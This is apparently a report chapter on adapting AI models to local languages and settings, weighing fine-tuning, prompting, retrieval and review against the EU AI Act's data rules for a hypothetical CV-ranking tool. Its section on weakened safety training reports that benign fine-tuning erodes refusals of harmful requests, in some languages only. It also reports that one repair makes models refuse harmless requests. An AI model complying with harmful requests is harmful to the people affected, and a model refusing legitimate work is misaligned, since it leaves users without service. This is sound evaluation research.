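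Another response is to train a specialist model in the local language and merge its parameters with the original model's, in the simplest case by averaging them. *BYOL* (2026) presents this as a way to add a language while preserving the original model's other languages and safety behaviour, without more training. Merging does not prevent every loss. AI Singapore also merged its models with Nemotron models, but the larger one's score for recognising unsafe content fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian and from 45.2 to 41.9 in Filipino, while rising in the other five languages.

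### Weakened safety training

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its training to refuse dangerous requests. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. It showed no such increase in English, so a company that checked only in English would have missed the problem. In other cases, fine-tuning made models refuse more often. Changes in general ability did not explain the differences.

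Hawkins and colleagues relied on an automatic judge. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) compared such a judge with human raters in *Lost in Refusal*. After they fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, the judge flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%. The increase was about as large when the training data contained no Korean. Three native speakers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written which answer, also found an increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's. The judge also flagged more answers to harmless questions after the fine-tuning, so its flags partly reflected a change in style.

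Nikkumbh and colleagues tested two repairs. One adjusts each training step so that it conflicts less with a set of safe refusals. It removed about two thirds of the rise the judge measured in Korean. The other adds those refusals to the training data. Five copies of 47 refusals lowered the rate further, but the model then refused more harmless requests. In a ranking tool, an unnecessary refusal could leave an applicant without a score.

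Neither study tested whether fine-tuning changes how a model treats applicants, but both suggest that a company should repeat its checks after fine-tuning, in every language its customers use, and have native speakers read some of the answers.

### When a country becomes its average answer

Suppose 60% of a country's people strongly agree with a statement and 40% strongly disagree. A model that predicts "strongly agree" for everyone is right 60% of the time, but its predictions leave out the minority's view. Training that rewards correct predictions can make a model more likely to predict the majority answer for everyone.

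In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained models on 100,000 World Values Survey answers from twelve countries, along with descriptions of the people who gave them, and tested the models on six other questions. The most accurate model had 70 billion parameters and was trained with DPO on pairs of contrasting answers. Its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% of the human figure to 50%. For Nigeria it was 11%, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries in the study.

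Adding randomness to the model's choice of answer did not restore the variety. Taking some answers from a model without the later stages of training partly restored it. In a separate test, this raised the spread from 51% to 62% overall, but Nigeria still reached only 36%. Six questions are too few to establish exact figures for any country, though the overall loss was consistent across the two model families that Ziaei fine-tuned with DPO.

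A ranking tool could go wrong in a similar way, even though it does not need to imitate survey answers. If most of the 4,000 applications come from nurses with uninterrupted careers in Finnish hospitals, the model may learn to treat such a career as a sign of a good nurse. Following the coverage approach, the company can include more applications from people with other backgrounds and test the model on those groups separately.

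### Scarce text and new base models

The settings that most need further training often have the least text to train on. Guo and colleagues searched 14,210 Arabic examples written by native speakers and found only 457 that concerned culture. For Wolof, adding continued pre-training on the available text before fine-tuning lowered the model's average score across all tests from 0.35 with fine-tuning alone to 0.30, just below the original model's 0.31.

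Developers can create more training text. *BYOL* uses a large multilingual model to rewrite low-quality web text and adds synthetic text to the real material. This increases the amount of text, but a model that knows little about a place is an unreliable source of new facts about it, and text translated from English still reflects the concerns of its English-language authors.

A model can also represent a language inefficiently. Models divide text into tokens by a fixed scheme, and Nemotron's needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION scheme. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's scheme because changing it would have meant altering other parts of the model, and it concludes that more data can't fully make up for the inefficiency. A company should therefore check how many tokens a model needs for Finnish text before paying to train it on more Finnish.

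Further training has to be repeated when the developer releases a new model, because an adapter fits only the parameters it was trained with. Continued pre-training of the two SEA-LION models took about 3,700 and 6,000 processor-hours, spread over 32 high-end processors. The software company's fine-tuning on 4,000 applications is a much smaller job. The company can reuse the applications, so most of the repeated work is testing.

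The new model may also need less adaptation, as the strongest models did in Québec, but a company can't assume it will. AI Singapore tested two Nemotron models of the same size, and the newer one scored slightly lower on the regional test, with 46.1 against the older one's 46.9. It therefore makes sense to test each new model unchanged first and train it further only if it falls short.

### Which reading of Article 10 further training satisfies

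Fine-tuning gives the software company a data set that it controls. It can record where the 4,000 applications came from, who judged them and how many were in Swedish, and it can add what is missing. The same holds for local text and preference ratings, because both are used to adjust the model's parameters and so meet the Act's definition of training data. A company that uses ratings should therefore be ready to explain why its raters are a suitable group. Such training makes the company a model developer only if it uses enough compute to pass the Commission's threshold.

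Under the added-data reading, fine-tuning on local data can be enough if the fine-tuning and test data meet the standards in Article 10. The company can no longer rely on the test-data reading once it trains the model.

Under the pre-training reading, fine-tuning is not enough, because the company would still have to examine the pre-training data for harmful biases. It could do this with a model such as Apertus, whose developers publish all the training data sets. But searching trillions of tokens would be a large task for a small company, and it would have to accept a model that is weaker in Finnish than Gemma 4 and probably even further behind the best commercial models.

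## Adapting the system: instructions, retrieval, limits on use and monitoring

A company that rents a model may be unable to retrain it, but it controls how the model is used. It writes the instructions that go with each CV, chooses which other documents to send, and decides which languages the tool accepts and when a recruiter takes over. These choices can supply a missing fact or keep a bad score from affecting a decision, but they don't change the model's parameters, so they can't improve its Finnish.

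### Stating the setting in the instructions

An instruction can name the country an answer is for. If the model has learned two conflicting answers, this can settle which one is right, as the earlier yes-or-no example showed. Researchers have mostly studied this with questions about values, by instructing a model to answer as a person from a given country would, which is called cultural prompting.

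Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested whether naming a country in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to that country's values. They gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten survey questions that are used to place countries on a map of values, with one axis from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular. When the prompt named no country, all five models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model that it was an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories in turn. GPT-4o's average distance from the named country on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers moved closer to those of 71% of the countries and territories.

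Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country helped when its default answers were far from that country's, but could do harm when they were already close. For Jordan, the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the country's fell from 4.10 to 0.36. In the worst case, Finland, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, although the default answers had been closer to Finland's than to any other country's.

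Those models are out of date, but later studies also found uneven gains. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models. Cultural prompting more than halved the average distance for Llama 3.3, from 2.22 to 0.97, but reduced it by less than a third for Llama 4, from 2.82 to 2.01. The researchers then had a program rewrite the instructions, keep the versions that worked best on some countries and test them on others. The best of these methods beat the handwritten instruction for every model except Llama 3.3, and reduced Llama 4's distance to 0.82.

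Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey of values and prompted them to answer as people from six countries. Prompting brought seven of the models closer to the six countries overall and moved Llama 3.1 further away. But when the models answered as French people, all eight were closer to the United States than to France, and their combined distance from France was 14% greater than with no prompting.

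The kind of request also affects how closely a model's answers match a country's survey results. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. They either stated the user's country, asked the model to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows how much each request narrowed the gap between the model's answers and the survey results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

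| Model | Approximate starting gap | User's country stated | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Stating the user's country closed about 2% of GPT-5.4's gap, while asking for a prediction closed about 21%. The remaining gap overstates the models' errors, because each model gave a single answer, while people in a population give different answers. If 60% of people choose "yes" and 40% choose "no", even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.4. The gap narrowed most on religion, gender roles and work, and less on trust in institutions and democracy.

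An instruction such as "this employer is in Finland" resembles the weakest of the three requests. The software company could instead ask the model to predict a Finnish recruiter's verdict, but the prediction might reflect the recruiter's prejudices. A safer instruction states the rule itself, such as "a three-year engineering degree does not qualify an applicant for this post", so that the model does not have to infer anything about Finns. The survey experiments did not test rules of this kind, so the company would have to check that the model follows them.

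The language of the instructions can also change a model's judgement. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models assessed depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English rather than Chinese. If the ranking tool used Finnish instructions for Finnish CVs and Swedish instructions for Swedish CVs, the instructions could cause a difference in scores. The company can check for this by scoring the same CVs with both sets of instructions.

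### Retrieving local documents

Retrieval can supply facts that a model lacks. The company splits its documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a CV arrives, the system converts a question about it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the instructions. A nurse is called a "sjukskötare" in the Swedish of Finland but a "sjuksköterska" in Sweden. A passage from a Finnish register of professions could let the model recognise "sjukskötare" as a full nursing qualification.

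*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval from a fixed collection of documents with web search. The collection held about 468,000 short texts on national cultures, and the system fetched five for each question. The researchers tested it with small versions of Gemini and GPT-4o and a small open model, OLMo 2, but only Gemini could also use web search.

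Gemini scored higher with search than with the other methods on questions about everyday life and social norms. On everyday life in Ethiopia, it scored 60.3% unaided, at most 62.9% with texts from the collection and 74.2% with search. When asked for the country's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid unaided, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the club Ethiopian Coffee. None of the texts retrieved from the collection mentioned the club.

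The fixed collection helped some models on some tests and not others. On social norms, the system often found a text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse, which could mislead the model. Having the model discard irrelevant texts only partly reduced the problem.

Search also made Gemini considerably more likely to choose a stereotyped answer when asked to guess a person's nationality from a trait such as being "a fighter". The right response to each of the roughly 4,600 questions was to say that it was unsure. Separately, nine people from each of ten countries rated stories that Gemini had written about their country. Neither search nor the collection significantly improved the ratings, although search sometimes made Gemini summarise a story instead of telling it, which lowered its ratings.

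Ranking applicants depends more on facts about diplomas than on a convincing local style, so the test results are fairly encouraging. They are also a reason to limit retrieval to documents the company has chosen, because a web search on an applicant's nationality could bring in opinions that should not affect hiring.

Retrieval works only if every step does. Suppose the collection contains the relevant rule for 90% of cases, the search finds it in 90% of those, and the model correctly applies 95% of the rules found. The tool then applies the right rule correctly in about 77% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). If the collection covers Finnish diplomas better than Swedish ones, the figure will be lower for applicants with Swedish diplomas, even though the model is the same.

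### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health operates 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to a general-purpose model during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open and acknowledge a red signal before they continue.

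*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adapted the tool without fine-tuning. The instructions to GPT-4o contain information about Penda, a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of notes that should receive each colour. Penda's staff also adjusted the thresholds. Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories. Clinicians would have had to change their record-keeping drastically to meet the model's standard, so Penda chose a more lenient one.

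The researchers, from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

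A randomised trial followed, which PATH (2025), a global health organisation, said would test whether the tool could reduce missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the university's experts helped run it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the model was again GPT-4o. The results are in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, who include staff of Penda and PATH as well as Kenyan and British researchers.

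The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial therefore neither established nor ruled out a benefit to patients' health.

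Neither study shows that GPT-4o's training data represent Kenyan primary care, because a model trained mostly on text about hospitals in rich countries can still flag that a clinician forgot to record a child's temperature. The studies compared the adapted tool with no AI rather than with GPT-4o without the local guidelines, so they can't show how much the adaptation contributed. They do show that researchers can measure how a system performs in its setting without seeing the model's training data.

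### A hypothetical mathematics tutor

The same caution would apply to a model used in schools. Suppose teachers in a country with little presence in the model's training data use it as a mathematics tutor for a term, and their students score 0.25 standard deviations higher than students in classes without it. If scores follow a normal distribution, that gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

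The teachers could correct a confusing explanation or replace an unsuitable example, so the gain would come from the model, teacher and lessons together. It would be weak evidence that the model's training data cover the country. Fractions work the same way everywhere, and a model could teach them well even if its training data contained little about the country's history or languages.

### Limits on use and review by people

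A limit on use works better when the software enforces it. The ranking tool could detect the language of each CV and score only those in Finnish, so recruiters would not have to remember the instructions. Like a written limit, this helps only if the excluded cases can be recognised and someone assesses them fairly by other means.

The company can instead keep using the tool across the whole market and send hard cases to recruiters. Suppose the tool would misjudge 100 of 1,000 applications, including half of the 80 whose diplomas are missing from the company's list. If recruiters assess those 80 and misjudge 10% of them, total errors fall by about a third, from 100 to 68, and recruiters read only 8% of the applications.

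The gain depends on how the tool selects cases for review. A company might rely on the model's stated confidence, but a model that misreads Swedish diplomas may do so confidently. If the 80 applications with the lowest confidence contained only eight errors, recruiters with the same 10% error rate would also make eight, and the review would not reduce the number of errors.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) suggests matching the form of review to the action. The system waits for a person's approval before taking an irreversible action. It can take a reversible action first and queue the case for review, and people check a sample of routine actions. A rejected applicant rarely gets a second chance at the same job, so rejections seem to count as irreversible.

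People don't always use good advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. A company that relies on human review therefore has to test the final decisions as well as the tool's scores.

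### Monitoring results by group

Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for before release. The software company might count, for each language, how often recruiters overrule the tool. Suppose the tool handles 100 applications in Swedish a month, and recruiters normally overrule it on 5% of them. An increase to 15% would stand out within a month, because the standard error of the monthly rate is about two percentage points. An increase to 7% would take about 475 applications, or nearly five months, to exceed two standard errors. Pooling figures from several employers would shorten the wait.

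How often recruiters overrule the tool is an imperfect measure of its performance, because the rate falls if they stop checking the rankings, even if the tool is getting worse. Employers also never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. To check for applicants the tool may have treated unfairly, the company can ask recruiters to assess a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the scores.

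Some changes should trigger a new test before anyone complains. Paul and Nandy give the example of a credit-advice chatbot whose operator replaces its documents three weeks after a compliance check. Its rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9%, but nobody repeats the check because the model is unchanged. Their framework requires a new assessment whenever a digital fingerprint of the document collection changes. A changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the new documents are wrong or leave out Swedish diplomas, so the company still needs test cases in each language.

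The framework has 43 automatic checks. One group changes only a demographic detail in a request and compares the responses. On two company systems, the checks found everything a manual expert audit had found and reduced the auditing work by about 75%.

### The legal status of retrieved documents

Retrieved documents influence the tool's answers, but they don't fit the AI Act's definition of training data, because retrieval doesn't adjust any learnable parameters. The same is true of examples written into the instructions, such as those in Penda's tool.

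Paul and Nandy nevertheless call the retrieval collection part of a system's "effective training data", because it influences the system's behaviour. In their view, a company that builds on someone else's model should document the layers it controls, including retrieved documents and any fine-tuning data, and rely on the developer's summary for the rest. This is sensible engineering. If a wrong entry about a diploma lowers a nurse's score, it makes no difference to her whether the entry was in the training data or in a document the tool retrieved. But showing that retrieved documents can have the same effect as training data doesn't easily override a definition of training data that refers to parameters.

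*Regulating AI Agents* also raises doubts, arguing that Article 10 "presumes a finite dataset" to which a provider can apply safeguards before release, whereas an agent may take in new data as it works. The argument is about personal data, not representativeness, but a collection that changes every day poses a similar difficulty. Retrieved documents also fall outside both readings of "training data" that the paper sets out, a narrow one that covers fine-tuning data and a broad one that adds the data used to train the model itself.

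They fit better under the Act's definition of input data, which includes data that a system acquires directly and uses to produce an output. Article 26(4) requires a deployer to ensure that input data are representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. If the software company maintains the collection, the employer doesn't control it. The company's duty under Article 10 concerns training, validation and test data, so neither may have a direct duty to make the collection representative.

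If the company tries twenty versions of its instructions on 500 applications and keeps the best, those applications may be validation data, though they are not training data. The Act defines validation data to include data used for tuning a system's "non-learnable parameters". If instructions count as such parameters, the 500 applications would have to meet the standards of Article 10, unless the company can rely on the exception in Article 10(6) for systems developed without training. Either way, the company needs other applications for the final test.

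The effect of system-level remedies therefore depends on which data Article 10 covers. If it covers pre-training data, retrieval and better instructions don't make those data more representative. If it covers only data that the company adds or uses for testing, the company still needs a test set, but these remedies can improve the results on it. Limits on use, by contrast, narrow the intended purpose and so change the setting that the data must suit.

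Article 10 leaves some room for such measures. Paragraph 2 requires providers to mitigate the biases they find. It also requires them to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to address those gaps. It does not state that adding data is the only way to do so.

### Other duties that apply

The Act's other requirements for high-risk systems cover much of what Article 10 may miss. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. If an outdated list of diplomas makes the ranking tool misjudge nurses, the company can breach this duty even if the list is not training data. Article 15 gives no figure for an appropriate level. Paul and Nandy propose that the provider state its own threshold for robustness in advance, based on its documented results and the state of the art, so that an auditor can challenge it.

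Under Article 9, the provider must keep identifying and reducing foreseeable risks while the system is in use. A collection with few Swedish documents is such a risk for a tool sold in Finland. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the risk assessment is continuous, while the data duties largely apply before release. For retrieval, the company could narrow this gap by reassessing the risks whenever it makes a major change to the documents.

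Article 13 requires the instructions for use to tell deployers how the system performs, including any differences between relevant groups. If the tool is less accurate for Swedish CVs, the employer in Tampere should learn this before using it. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and disregard or reverse its output. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, however, deployers have no clear duty to carry out the more complex oversight measures. A plan that sends hard cases to recruiters could therefore fail because an employer assigns too few recruiters.

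These duties are mostly about results and risks. They would not prohibit a one-sided document collection if the tool still ranked everyone correctly.

### Further training and system changes compared

Each remedy suits a different kind of gap.

| Remedy | Gap it suits | Main cost | When the model changes | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Weak command of a language | Text and computing | Repeat the training | Tests of the language and of older skills |
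| Fine-tuning | Poor judgement on a local task | Thousands of judged examples | Retrain on the same examples | Tests on new cases, by group |
| Instructions | A known rule that the model does not apply | Staff time | Keep the text and retest | The same cases with and without the rule |
| Retrieval | Missing or changing facts | Upkeep of documents | Keep the documents and retest | Checks that the tool finds and uses the right passage |
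| Limits on use | Groups that the tool serves badly and can recognise | Lost sales and manual work | Reconsider the limits | Evidence that the tool catches excluded cases |
| Human review | Hard cases that a rule can identify | Recruiters' time | Reconsider which cases to send | Accuracy of the final decisions |
| Monitoring | Problems that earlier tests missed | Data from employers | Set a new baseline | Enough cases in each group to show a change |

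System changes usually take less work to start than fine-tuning. If recruiters spend ten minutes on each of 4,000 applications, preparing new examples for fine-tuning takes about 670 hours, while a page of rules might take a few days to write. Running costs can also be low. In the Kenyan trial, the model cost an average of four US cents per patient, including the local instructions. Human review is the exception, because its cost rises with every application the tool sends to a recruiter.

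A company can also reuse instructions and documents with a new model more easily than it can reuse an adapter. Penda designed its tool so that it could replace GPT-4o and keep the rest. But Eren and colleagues found that the same wording can affect models differently, so Penda has to repeat its tests after each change of model.

Facts that change belong in documents the system retrieves, where the company can update them quickly. If Finland starts to recognise a foreign diploma, the company can change one passage the same day. A model fine-tuned on older decisions may have learned to mark that diploma down, and the new passage would have to override that training.

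The company can often use a small experiment to find out which remedy it needs. For the Swedish-speaking nurses whom the tool ranked too low, it adds the correct information about their diplomas to the instructions by hand and runs the tool again. If this corrects the rankings, the model lacked that information, and retrieval may be enough. If the rankings are still wrong, the model may be misreading the Swedish or misjudging the careers, and the company has to consider further training, another model or giving those applications to a recruiter.
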